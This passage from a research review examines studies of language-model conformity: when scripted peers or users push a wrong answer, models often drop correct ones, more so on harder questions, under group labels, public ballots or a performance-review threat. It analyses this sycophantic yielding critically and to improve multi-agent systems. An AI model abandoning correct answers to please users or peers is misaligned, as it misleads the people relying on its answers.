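However, a model can be certain because it has a fixed preference for one letter. If it always answers A when it cannot distinguish two similar colours, it will be certain on all such pictures and correct on about half of them, and the filter will keep the correct half. Bellina and colleagues varied the position of the right answer from picture to picture, but they do not report showing the same picture with the two sides swapped, which would reveal such a preference. If this happened often at the hardest levels, some of the correct answers that the model gave up there came from the preference rather than from distinguishing the colours.

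A more basic ambiguity is that colour distance measures two things. As the wrong square gets closer in colour to the reference, the matching square becomes harder to identify, but the group's answer also becomes less wrong. The size of the group's error mattered to Asch's subjects too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found something similar with words. With ten participants, the average shift was 30 points towards a word close in meaning to the model's usual word, 24 points towards a word of medium closeness and zero towards a distant word. Near words were not clearly more influential than medium ones, but both were much more influential than distant ones.

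The rise with difficulty could therefore occur because the model is less able to identify the right answer, because the wrong one is more plausible, or both. An experimenter could separate these causes by making the picture harder to read without bringing the two colours closer together. Jawaid and colleagues added visual noise to their images, but in a separate experiment without peers.

### Does confidence make no difference?

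Bellina and colleagues also asked whether conformity depends on how strongly a model favours the right answer. They measured this by the logit of the correct letter, which is the model's raw score for that letter before scores are converted into probabilities. They ran a regression over all the models with difficulty and the logit as predictors. In the main text, the coefficient for difficulty on the colour task is β = 0.657 (p < 10⁻⁹), while the logit has no significant effect (p = 0.46).

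The regression uses each model's values rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A coefficient of 0.657 therefore means that, at the same logit, conformity rises by about 66 per cent of a model's range from its easiest pictures to its hardest.

The supplement gives results for all three tasks:

| Task | Coefficient for difficulty | Coefficient for logit | p-value for logit | Variance explained |
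|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | −0.570 | −0.123 | 0.090 | 30% |
| Colours | −0.909 | −0.056 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Dots | −0.548 | −0.193 | 0.053 | 23% |

The colour results do not match the main text. The minus sign probably arises because the variable called "task difficulty" records the distance between the colours, so higher values mean easier pictures. But reversing the sign would turn −0.909 into 0.909, not 0.657, and the p-values for the logit also differ. Bellina and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Difficulty is a strong predictor in both versions, so the main finding holds, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

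The evidence that a model's confidence has no effect is less secure. All three coefficients for the logit are negative, as expected if models gave up strongly favoured answers less readily. The result for dots narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to zero. Bellina and colleagues interpret this as no significant effect, but the data are also compatible with a fairly large one.

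The choice of pictures makes an effect harder to find. With two options, a model's probability of answering A depends on the difference between the two logits:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)))

If A's logit is 10 higher than B's, the probability is 0.99995. If it is 20 higher, the probability is about two billionths below 1. Keeping only pictures with a probability of 1 removes all the cases in which the model was unsure, so the comparison is only among extremely confident answers. A real effect of confidence could easily be too small to detect in so narrow a range.

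The formula also shows that the regression measures confidence poorly. Confidence depends on the difference between the logits, but the regression uses only the logit of the correct letter. If both logits go up by five, that measure rises but the probability stays the same. The logit is therefore a noisy measure of confidence, whereas colour distance is an exact measure of difficulty. Because of this mismatch, the regression would still attribute much of the effect to difficulty even if difficulty increased conformity only by making the model less confident. Confidence may well matter here, as Zhu and colleagues found that it did on text questions.

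In *Conformity in LLMs*, slides for a May 2025 talk, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2025) described using a wider range of pictures. To study ambiguity, they chose 100 additional pictures per model, with solo probabilities spread between 0 and 1. Such pictures would test confidence much better, but the 2026 paper uses only pictures that the models solved with certainty.

### Larger models near their limit

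Bellina and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks because they are more capable, but "remain vulnerable when operating at their competence boundary". In the discussion, they instead write that models with a few billion to tens of billions of parameters show similar patterns, and that susceptibility is not a by-product of limited competence.

These statements could both be true. A colour difference that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so the large model would conform less on the same picture. If each model saw pictures that were equally hard for it, the large model's advantage might disappear. The 2025 slides contain a similar argument, with a warning that comparing models on a fixed task is risky because ambiguity has a strong effect.

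At that stage, Bellina and colleagues tried to make the models comparable by using pictures that the models, when alone, answered correctly with a probability between 0.9 and 1. The trend with model size then seemed to go in opposite directions in the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote that the overall trend "seems positive (maybe U shaped?)" but needed more analysis.

The 2026 paper does not include that analysis. Its supplement plots conformity against group size for each family, and all the models conform, but the paper reports no coefficient or significance test for model size. The regression cannot replace it, because it can show that models share a pattern but not that they are equally vulnerable. Rescaling removes differences in the overall level of conformity: if one model's error probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 with difficulty and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, both become a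 rise from 0 to 1.

The data therefore support the paper's discussion better than its abstract, and they support only a modest version of the discussion's claim. Models with 3 to 34 billion parameters all conformed, and across them conformity was higher on harder pictures. The paper does not test whether larger models lose their advantage at the limit of their own competence. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Soffer and colleagues cite it as a finding.

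Bellina and colleagues also do not report how often each model failed alone at each difficulty level before they discarded the pictures it got wrong, so it is unclear how close the experiment came to the limit of each model's competence. The hardest level might be just short of the point where a model's solo answers become unreliable, or well short of it, and this could differ between models. The experiment has no data beyond that point, and the peers in its difficulty trials were always wrong, so it does not show whether a model that needed help would have accepted it.

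## Do models yield more on the questions they find harder?

Models usually yield more on harder exam subjects and harder tasks. Agents mostly exchange text, and text questions have no exact scale of difficulty like the distance between two colours, so researchers measure difficulty by how often models get that kind of question wrong on their own. Difficulty may not fully explain the pattern, because lucky guesses also become more common as accuracy falls, and hard questions often differ from easy ones in other ways, including whether a model can check the answer itself.

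### Fifty-seven exam subjects

In an early study, Zhu and colleagues compared conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model conformed more in the subjects where it was less accurate alone. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.78, which means that accuracy accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in conformity between subjects. They also found that the model conformed more when counting objects than on simpler tasks, but those tasks differed in format as well as difficulty.

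Zhu and colleagues also compared individual MMLU questions. When answering alone, models were more confident on the questions where they never adopted the group's answer, however many participants gave it, than on those where they adopted it at least once (p < 0.001). The result was similar on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, where the researchers estimated confidence from how consistently a model answered. Conformity therefore seems to be related to a model's uncertainty about the particular question, and not just to something about the harder subjects. This doesn't rule out that the answers the models abandoned were lucky guesses, because a model that guesses is also unsure.

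### Twenty-three models and three tests

Hussain and Nielbo published a much larger experiment in August 2026, testing 23 open-weight models from 19 families, dating from 2023 to 2026. The models answered 14,042 questions from MMLU, the 427 science questions of GPQA and 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each SimpleQA question, GPT-4o mini wrote a plausible wrong answer for the peers to give. Without peers, the models answered only 9.4 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the conformity test on SimpleQA covers only the small share of facts they could recall.

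Each model faced five levels of pressure on the questions it had answered correctly. The table shows the average conformity rate at each level.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three gave the wrong answer and one the correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four gave the wrong answer plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
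| Four gave it and said they were absolutely certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four gave it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The differences between the tests are large at every level. A single wrong peer overturned more correct answers on GPQA than four did on MMLU. Individual models show the same pattern as the averages. All 23 conformed more on GPQA than on MMLU when four peers agreed, and 22 conformed more on SimpleQA than on MMLU. The two harder tests differ less consistently, with 18 models conforming more on SimpleQA than on GPQA.

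Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity on all three tests, by 7.5 points on MMLU and about 16 on SimpleQA. The change meant that the model saw one fewer wrong answer and also saw the right one. But models still adopted the wrong answer more often when three peers gave it and one correct peer disagreed than when a single peer gave it unopposed. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct peer helped very little on average, but their test had only one correct peer among seven.

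On each test, at least 21 of the 23 models were persuaded less by peers who said they were certain than by peers who simply gave the answer. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat stated confidence as a reason for suspicion. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in four smaller and older models, which conformed more when participants used phrases such as "I am sure it is Kings" than when they spoke neutrally. Differences between the models or the particular phrases might explain the conflicting results. Hussain and Nielbo used only one wording for certainty, so their result is weak evidence about confident peers in general.

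The short reason, a vague remark about the "standard interpretation", also made little difference on the harder tests. It raised average conformity by 0.1 points on GPQA, where 12 of the 23 models conformed more, and by 3.2 points on SimpleQA.

### How much of the pattern is guessing?

Hussain and Nielbo repeated the comparison of the 57 MMLU subjects, averaging each subject's results over all 23 of their models. The correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92, stronger than in the earlier study. Part of the difference probably comes from the averaging, because the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions and a single model's rate in a subject is much noisier than the average. A correlation also measures only how closely the subjects follow a line, not how much conformity changes with accuracy.

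Lucky guesses could produce a correlation of this kind by themselves. If a model with solo accuracy p either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options, the share of its correct answers that are guesses is

g = (1 − p) / 3p

At 90 per cent accuracy, about 4 per cent of the correct answers are guesses, and at 50 per cent accuracy a third of them are. If the model gave up 14.3 per cent of known answers and 85.4 per cent of guesses, as in the earlier example, its conformity rate would be about 17 per cent in the easier subject and 38 per cent in the harder one.

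When Hussain and Nielbo filter out guesses, the gap in conformity between MMLU and GPQA falls from 32 points to about 20. Less accurate models still conformed more after filtering, but they do not report whether the same pattern held across subjects. The correlation of −0.92 across subjects therefore still includes the effect of guessing.

The SimpleQA results are better evidence that guessing isn't the whole explanation. SimpleQA has no answer options, so a blind guess is very unlikely to be correct, yet four wrong peers overturned 71 per cent of correct answers. A model with partial knowledge can still guess correctly, for instance if it knows the decade of an event and picks the right year, but such guesses are unlikely to account for most of the correct answers.

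Of the GPQA questions they had answered correctly, models conformed on 62.5 per cent in chemistry, 52.3 per cent in physics and 39.5 per cent in biology. These differences are harder to interpret because Hussain and Nielbo don't report solo accuracy for each science. The models may have guessed more often in chemistry, or they may have been less willing to trust a correct answer.

### Harder tasks and weaker models

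Soffer and colleagues (September 2026) studied 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared subjects to see whether models yield more on hard questions. They also looked at whether models that find questions harder in general yield more in general.

There were nine tasks. One was a text version of Asch's line comparison, with rows of symbols for the lines. Two used MMLU questions, one at high-school level and one at college level, from the same five scientific and technical fields so that the level changed more than the content. Two were the easy and harder parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Three were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. The last was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. In every task, seven peers gave the same wrong letter without a reason, and the model had to answer immediately.

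Soffer and colleagues then ranked the tasks by difficulty separately for each model, using the accuracy of the other eleven models. This avoids using the same answers to define difficulty and to select the questions for the conformity test. The average rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.48, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.75. Models therefore tended to conform more on harder tasks, but with many exceptions. When the researchers averaged conformity over the models before computing the correlation, the correlation across the nine tasks was 0.70, although with so few tasks the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.93.

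This method doesn't remove lucky guesses, because tasks that are hard for eleven models are usually hard for the twelfth. The number of options also varied from three to ten. Random guessing is a weaker explanation on MMLU-Pro, though, because its questions have more options. For a model with 50 per cent accuracy, random guesses would account for only about 11 per cent of the correct answers with ten options, compared with 33 per cent with four. Four of the twelve models still conformed on 32 to 40 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly alone.

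Average accuracy did not significantly predict average conformity across the 12 models (rank correlation −0.45, interval −0.81 to 0.17). A study this small can reliably detect only a strong relation, so the result is weak evidence that accuracy makes no difference. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found significant correlations of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. The correlations were negative in both studies, and the larger study gives better reason to think that more accurate models conform less.

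Accuracy is still a poor predictor of how much a particular model will conform, because models differ widely for other reasons. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, conformity to four wrong peers ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent on MMLU and from 10.1 to 97.6 per cent on GPQA. The model that conformed least on both, Yi-1.5 34B, still gave up 63 per cent of its correct answers on SimpleQA. Someone choosing a model for a group of agents could not safely infer its behaviour on factual recall from its behaviour on multiple-choice questions.

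Soffer and colleagues also found that, within each task, the more accurate models did not conform less. The average correlation between accuracy and conformity was 0.15, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.52. If conformity depended mainly on how close a question was to a model's own limit, the correlation should have been clearly negative, as it was on MMLU in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

A fixed preference for one letter might explain this. A weak model that nearly always answers A will keep doing so whatever its peers answer, so it would seem to resist the group on a task it can hardly do. Soffer and colleagues warn that a conformity rate near zero can come from a task the model barely solved. When they let the models reason in writing before answering, which should weaken such a preference, the average correlation within tasks became −0.42 and statistically significant. But they did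 not test the explanation directly, and reasoning changes much more than the choice of letters.

### A trial with uncertain diagnoses

A question can also be uncertain because experts disagree about how to answer it, even if a model always gives the accepted answer. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues tested this with one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (2025). They chose three tasks with decreasing diagnostic certainty, each with three options: picking the circle most like a target circle, identifying a brain tumour in a medical image, and judging from a child's drawing of a house whether the child's emotional state indicated depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or typical development.

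Hadar Shoval and colleagues collected the data in September 2024 through the ordinary chat interface. They ran ten trials of each task under each condition, with a new chat for every trial. In the full-pressure condition, five peers in a row gave wrong answers. In the partial-pressure condition, some peers were correct. The table shows how many of the ten answers were correct.

| Task | No peers | All peers wrong | Some peers correct |
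|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Identifying a tumour | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Interpreting a drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity increased systematically with diagnostic uncertainty, but the data do not support a steady increase. The model's scores on the circle and tumour tasks differed by only one answer when all the peers were wrong, and their order reversed when some peers were correct. The main difference is between the drawing task and the other two. It is clearest in the condition with some correct peers, where the model got 8 of 10 circles and all the tumours right, but none of the drawings.

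The trial's significance tests compare each task with and without peers but do not test whether one task produced more errors than another. For the results with all peers wrong, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.03 for drawings against circles and p = 0.09 for drawings against tumours. The trial is also too small to show that the tasks were equally easy for GPT-4o without peers, because ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 70 per cent.

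A more serious problem is that the peers' expertise changed along with the task. The prompts called them participants in the circle task, doctors in the tumour task and psychiatrists in the drawing task. Other experiments have found that authority increases conformity, so GPT-4o might have yielded to the psychiatrists because of their title. Yielding might also have been sensible. House drawings, unlike images of tumours, have no definite diagnostic meaning, and Hadar Shoval and colleagues used expert consensus to define the correct answers. If five psychiatrists agree on a different interpretation, that is reasonable evidence against such an answer. The trial suggests that conformity can be extreme where a model has only opinion to rely on, but it adds little to the evidence on questions with a definite answer.

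### Hard to answer or hard to check?

Hussain and Nielbo argue that whether a model yields depends on whether it can verify an answer independently of the group. A model can check a sum by redoing the calculation. If it remembers that a bridge opened in 1931 and four peers say 1934, it usually has no way to work out the date and can only weigh its memory against their answers. Harder questions are not always harder to check, since a model can redo a long calculation but cannot derive even a date it recalls easily.

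The SimpleQA results fit this account. Models gave up 77.5 per cent of their correct answers when the answer was a number and 74.4 per cent when it was a date, but 59.8 per cent when it was a person's name. A name may be easier to check because a model can use other facts about the person. If the peers name a footballer, for example, that person is unlikely to have discovered a comet. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to conformity across models (r = −0.17), and Hussain and Nielbo reason that having learned more facts does not help a model check any one of them. But all the models had low accuracy on SimpleQA, and a relation is hard to detect when accuracy varies so little.

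The difference between numbers and names has other possible explanations. Hussain and Nielbo do not report solo accuracy for each type of answer, so the models may have known the numbers less well. The wrong numbers and dates may also have been closer to the truth than the wrong names, since a date can be off by only three years, while another person's name is usually a completely different answer. Models that looked at coloured squares yielded more when the wrong colour was closer to the right one.

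MMLU allows a more direct comparison, because some of its subjects are hard but checkable. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the 57 subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually derive, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and anatomy. They did this after seeing the overall pattern in their results, which could have biased the sorting, but a rater given only the written criterion agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects.

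The models found the derivable subjects harder, averaging 66.0 per cent accuracy against 79.2 per cent in the recall subjects. They also resisted the group less in the derivable subjects, keeping 70.7 per cent of their correct answers against 76.3 per cent. This difference fits the view that models yield more on harder questions. If being able to check an answer in principle protected models from the group, they should have resisted more in the derivable subjects despite the difficulty.

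Guessing could account for this gap too. By the formula above, guesses make up about 17 per cent of the correct answers in the derivable subjects and 9 per cent in the recall subjects. If models gave up 14.3 per cent of known answers and 85.4 per cent of guesses in both groups, conformity would be about 6 points higher in the derivable subjects, close to the observed 5.6-point difference in resistance. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that difficulty and checkability explain little of the gap beyond what the number of lucky guesses explains.

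Being able to derive an answer also helps a model little if it has no room to do so. Nearly all the models in this comparison had to respond with a single letter, so they could not work through a physics problem in writing. When Hussain and Nielbo let the models reason step by step first, resistance rose by 7.2 points in the derivable subjects, to 77.9 per cent. In the recall subjects it rose by only 0.9 points, to 77.1 per cent, a change indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence that checking matters, because reasoning first helped only in the subjects where models could work out the answer.

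But reasoning also makes a question easier if its answer can be worked out. A model that guessed the answer to an equation correctly may be able to solve it when it can write out the steps, and it then knows the answer instead of guessing. Hussain and Nielbo did not measure how accurate the models were when they reasoned without peers, so the improvement could come from checking the peers' answer, from being better at the question, or from both. For a calculation, the two may be nearly the same, since the model checks the answer by solving the problem.

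Soffer and colleagues did let their models reason in the solo condition as well. With reasoning, average conformity fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, but the models still tended to conform more on harder tasks (rank correlation 0.52). More accurate models also conformed significantly less on average when they reasoned (−0.66), but not clearly so when they answered immediately. Competence therefore seems to protect models more when they can reason before answering, but reasoning does not remove the effect of difficulty.

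These experiments only partly separate difficulty from checkability. When models answer immediately, accuracy predicts conformity better than whether someone could in principle derive the answer, although guessing may explain much of that. When models reason first, difficulty and checkability are almost inseparable for calculations. Recall offers a cleaner test, because a model can seldom work out a fact it doesn't remember. An experimenter could choose dates, names and calculations that the same model answers correctly equally often alone, use one answer format, and give the peers wrong answers that the model finds equally plausible. If the model still abandoned correct answers more readily on dates than on calculations, that would show that checkability matters in its own right.

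## Why would the pull of a group grow near the limit?

A model near its limit has weaker grounds for its own answer, and three explanations predict that it will then yield to the group more often. It may treat its peers' answers as evidence, which counts for more when its own evidence is weak. It may tend to defer to others whether or not it is in doubt. Or it may copy an answer because that answer appears several times in the prompt. If models weigh evidence, yielding near the limit is often reasonable, and they mainly need better information about their peers. If they copy, presenting the same answers differently might be enough to make them yield less.

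### Peers' answers as evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its own answer a probability c before seeing any peers. Its odds of being right are c/(1 − c), so a confidence of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that each peer is right with probability q, independently of the others.

Now one peer gives the other answer. If the model is right, the peer has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − q. If the model is wrong, the peer is right, which happens with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its odds by (1 − q)/q, and it should do so once for each peer who disagrees. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

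log-odds after n dissenting peers = ln[c / (1 − c)] − n × ln[q / (1 − q)]

If four peers who are each right 70 per cent of the time disagree with the model, it should divide its odds of being right by (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. It should switch to their answer if the result is below 1. The table shows the confidence the model should have left.

| Confidence alone | After four independent peers disagree | If the four are copies that count as one |
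|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77% | 98% |
| 75% | 9% | 56% |

A model facing these peers should therefore keep its answer if it is 99 per cent sure, but give it up if it is 75 per cent sure. The threshold is about 97 per cent. Yielding can be reasonable for a model near the limit of its competence, even though an experiment with scripted peers counts it as an error because the experimenter had them give wrong answers.

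The last column shows how a model could go wrong by treating dependent peers as independent. Four copies of one model that always give the same answer give only as much evidence as one peer, so a model that is 75 per cent sure of its own answer should keep it.

Even a suspicion that peers are copies should greatly reduce the weight an agent gives to their agreement. If there is an even chance that four peers are copies, their agreement counts for only about 1.3 independent peers, and it lowers the agent's confidence in a contrary answer from 75 per cent to about 50. Unanimity is a sign of copying, because copies always agree, while four independent peers of this quality would all agree only about a quarter of the time. Different models can also share errors, so a group's agreement counts for somewhere between one independent peer and as many as the group has members.

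More options make agreement stronger evidence, as long as the peers' mistakes are independent and random. With four options, peers who err at random would rarely choose the same wrong one. Four peers who agree on a different answer should then lower a model's confidence in its own answer from 99 per cent to about 11 per cent, if the model spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other options. Real mistakes are less random, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone.

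### The same push against a weaker preference

The formula justifies more yielding on harder questions only if the peers' reliability falls more slowly than the model's own confidence. A question that is hard for the model is probably hard for its peers too, which lowers q as well as c. If each peer is exactly as reliable as the model, two or more independent dissenters always outweigh it, and by a wider margin on easy questions than on hard ones. Deutsch and Gerard had a similar reservation about tasks that are visibly hard for everyone.

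Most experimental prompts do not include the peers' accuracy. A model might therefore act as if the peers' reliability were the same on every question, and so defer to them more as its own confidence fell.

The same pattern would appear if the peers' influence had nothing to do with evidence. If a habit of deference, or the mere repetition of a letter, always moved the log-odds by the same amount as the four peers in the table, it would also lower a confidence of 99 per cent to 77, and one of 75 per cent to 9. A constant pull overturns more answers when the model's preference is weaker, so the pull of the group need not grow near the limit to produce this pattern.

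Researchers therefore cannot tell which explanation is right just from seeing that agents conform more as tasks get harder. They have to vary something that matters under one explanation but not under another, such as the peers' accuracy, their identity or how many times an answer appears.

### What models do with stated accuracy

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, received the numbers they needed to weigh their peers' answers correctly. In the medical version, the model chose between two equally likely diagnoses. It saw one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7 per cent of the time, and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, who were each right equally often. Every source was 55 per cent accurate in a legal version and 70 per cent accurate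 in an investment version. The models reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence level.

They did respond to evidence. When the evidence favoured one answer by the equivalent of only a single source, they chose that answer 85 to 94 per cent of the time. When the evidence was stronger, they chose the favoured answer at least 98 per cent of the time and became more confident.

The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, so a higher weight means the models relied on a source too much.

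| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of own clue | Weight of human advisers | Weight of AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The models gave their advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where every source was barely better than chance. When their own clue and the advice were equally strong evidence for opposite answers, they followed the clue 40 per cent of the time in the legal task, 54 per cent in the medical task and 61 per cent in the investment task. These rates differed widely between models. The researchers interpret the legal result as a shift towards "normative-like" conformity under high uncertainty.

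A simpler explanation is that the models adjusted too little to the stated accuracy of their advisers. The weights imply that the models treated the advisers as right about 58, 61 and 65 per cent of the time, when the true figures were 55, 67 and 70. They underrated good advisers and slightly overrated poor ones, which they could do without any wish to fit in. But the models adjusted better to the accuracy of their own clue, so the problem seems to be worse for other people's answers.

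The experiment has only one task at each level of accuracy, so something about the legal story could explain the difference. The models were also working from given probabilities, not answering questions near the limit of their knowledge. The result is still relevant there because peers who find a question as hard as the model does may also be barely better than chance. If models overrate such peers, they will defer to them more than the evidence justifies.

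### Yielding without doubt

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish yielding out of doubt from yielding for other reasons. In their framework, MUSE, the pressure comes from a user rather than peers, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of agents.

MUSE estimates a model's doubt by asking it the same multiple-choice question many times with random sampling. Six open-weight models of 24 to 70 billion parameters answered each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 answered a smaller set of questions 50 times each. If p(a) is the share of answers that name option a, the entropy is

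H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy is zero if the model gives the same answer every time, 1 bit if it divides its answers evenly between two options, and 2 bits if it divides them evenly among four.

Guo and colleagues then cut each ten-option question to the right answer and three wrong ones. After the model chose, the user suggested a new, always wrong option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The researchers counted every switch, including switches from wrong answers, so their figures are not conformity rates in the usual sense. The table gives the average switch rate over the seven models.

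| Task | Zero entropy | Entropy above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Doubt raised the switch rate in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, though in a few the difference was a fraction of a point. The largest rise was for Llama 3.3 70B in economics, from 7.0 to 77.2 per cent. But its overall switch rate was only 9.9 per cent, which implies that it was uncertain on about 4 per cent of the questions, or roughly 35. About two-thirds of its switches came on questions where it had shown no doubt. For GPT-5.4 in economics, the share was about 70 per cent. Doubt makes a model more likely to switch on a given question, but a model can show doubt so rarely that most of its switches happen on questions where it showed none.

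Guo and colleagues call the yielding at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", which is too strong for two reasons. First, the standard prompt was only a request to consider an alternative, with no opinion expressed, and Hu and Qu's models dropped about a tenth of their correct answers when merely asked to double-check. Second, a model can be consistently wrong. If the shortened list leaves out its preferred wrong answer and the user then suggests that answer, a model that switches is returning to its original choice. This would happen more often on questions that models often get wrong.

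The same problem affects the test of plausibility. Models switched more often, both with and without doubt, when the suggestion was the wrong option they had chosen most often in the repeated trials. This fits a model that weighs a suggestion against what it already believes. But for any question the model usually got wrong, the suggestion was its own usual answer.

Guo and colleagues also varied who supported the suggestion. Models generally switched more often when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt was neutral, and more often still when the opinion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. In economics, the claim of expertise raised the switch rate of Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 even at zero entropy, while in GPT-5.4 it had an effect only when the model was uncertain. Giving an expert's opinion more weight is reasonable, so this result is compatible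 with both deference and weighing evidence.

### Labels and audiences

Experiments with meaningless labels give clearer evidence that models defer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a blue group and told them that their seven peers were all blue or all green. The models adopted wrong answers from blue peers 16.4 per cent of the time, and the same answers from green peers 4.2 per cent of the time. A peer's colour has no bearing on how likely the peer is to be right, so a model that weighed only evidence would have treated the two groups alike.

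The effect of a correct peer is even harder to explain as evidence. When peers have no labels, Hussain and Nielbo attribute the influence of a single correct dissenter to its answer rather than to the break in unanimity. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, a correct peer from the other group raised the rate at which models followed their own group's wrong answer from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. By the formula, a vote for the right answer should do this only if the model thinks members of the other group are usually wrong.

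When the models reasoned before answering, most of these differences shrank. Conformity was then 8.0 per cent with blue peers and 4.8 per cent with green ones. The labels therefore seem to matter most when a model answers without reasoning first.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no correct answer. Models took part in a meeting of 20 participants voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that a few other participants preferred the other fruit. One version said that the ballot was secret, and another that everyone would see the model's name and vote.

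When four others opposed them, four of the six models gave up their assigned preference more often if the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot alone, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of these changes. The result for most models matches the earlier picture experiments, where an audience also tended to increase conformity.

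The difference between the open and secret ballots is decent evidence that being seen affects a model's output, because going along with colleagues' taste in fruit is equally reasonable in both. The models may still have taken the sentence about visibility as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. And since no choice of fruit is right or wrong, the experiment can't show whether such influence grows near the limit of a model's competence.

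Bito and colleagues also gave the models a history of earlier meetings in which the others had always backed one speaker. Four of the six models then agreed with that speaker more often. When a different speaker wore the same colour shirt as the popular speaker, three models followed that different speaker more often than one in another colour, one did so less often and two never conformed. The shirt results are weak evidence, but they resemble the effect of the blue and green labels.

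Explicit instructions to be agreeable explain only part of this conformity. In an experiment in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private dissenting belief took part in a group conversation. Removing the goal of fitting in from their prompts lowered conformity by an average of 14 percentage points across eight models, and removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered it by about 3 points. Some conformity remained when both were removed, leaving the agents with only their private belief and the conversation.

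### Copying repeated answers

Language models learn by predicting text, and in ordinary text, when five speakers have just given the same answer, the sixth often gives it too. A model could therefore repeat the group's answer without treating it as evidence or deferring to anyone.

Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of this in a model's attention, the weights it assigns to earlier parts of the text as it produces each word. They made a heatmap of Llama 3 8B's attention over the prompt for a multiple-choice question about neural networks, where the other participants had all chosen B. The model also answered B, and it attended heavily to the repeated letter rather than to the stated number of participants.

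They then replaced the individual replies with one sentence from an organiser saying that all the participants before the model had chosen B. The model attended less to the group's choice and gave the right answer. Such summaries substantially reduced conformity across the four models they tested.

The heatmap is weak evidence, because it shows a single question, and a high attention weight does not prove that the model's answer depended on that part of the text. The comparison with the summary is much better evidence. Both prompts report the same unanimous choice, so a model that only weighed evidence should respond to them in the same way. But besides changing the number of repetitions, the summary has an organiser report the answers instead of the participants giving them in turn, and it leaves no sequence of replies for the model to continue.

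Hu and Qu's results suggest that repetition isn't necessary. In two of their models, a single unattributed assertion overturned more than 90 per cent of correct answers. Zhu and colleagues compare conformity to in-context learning, in which a model uses information from the prompt in place of what it learned in training. This could explain why one assertion is enough to change an answer, whether it comes from a peer, comes from a document or has no stated source.

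The newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested were easier to sway when their usual word was not an option. When they had to choose between two words they had never produced for that sentence, one close in meaning to their usual word and one moderately close, the group shifted their choices by 43 points. When they had to choose between their usual word and one of these two, the group shifted their choices away from the usual word by 24 to 30 points. The models did not simply copy the group, since even ten participants did not move them towards a word far in meaning from their usual one.

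The formula predicts this if the models have weaker preferences between two second-best words. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call a shift towards a model's own words informational influence, and say that a shift towards words it never produced is closer to normative influence. A single process that weighs the group against the plausibility of each word would explain both.

The effect of group size fits the formula less well. Ten independent participants should move the log-odds twice as far as five, but the average shift hardly changed between five and ten. The models may have treated the later participants as repeating the earlier ones, which would be sensible. Or perhaps five participants were enough to change some answers completely, and no number would have changed the rest.

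### Inside the model

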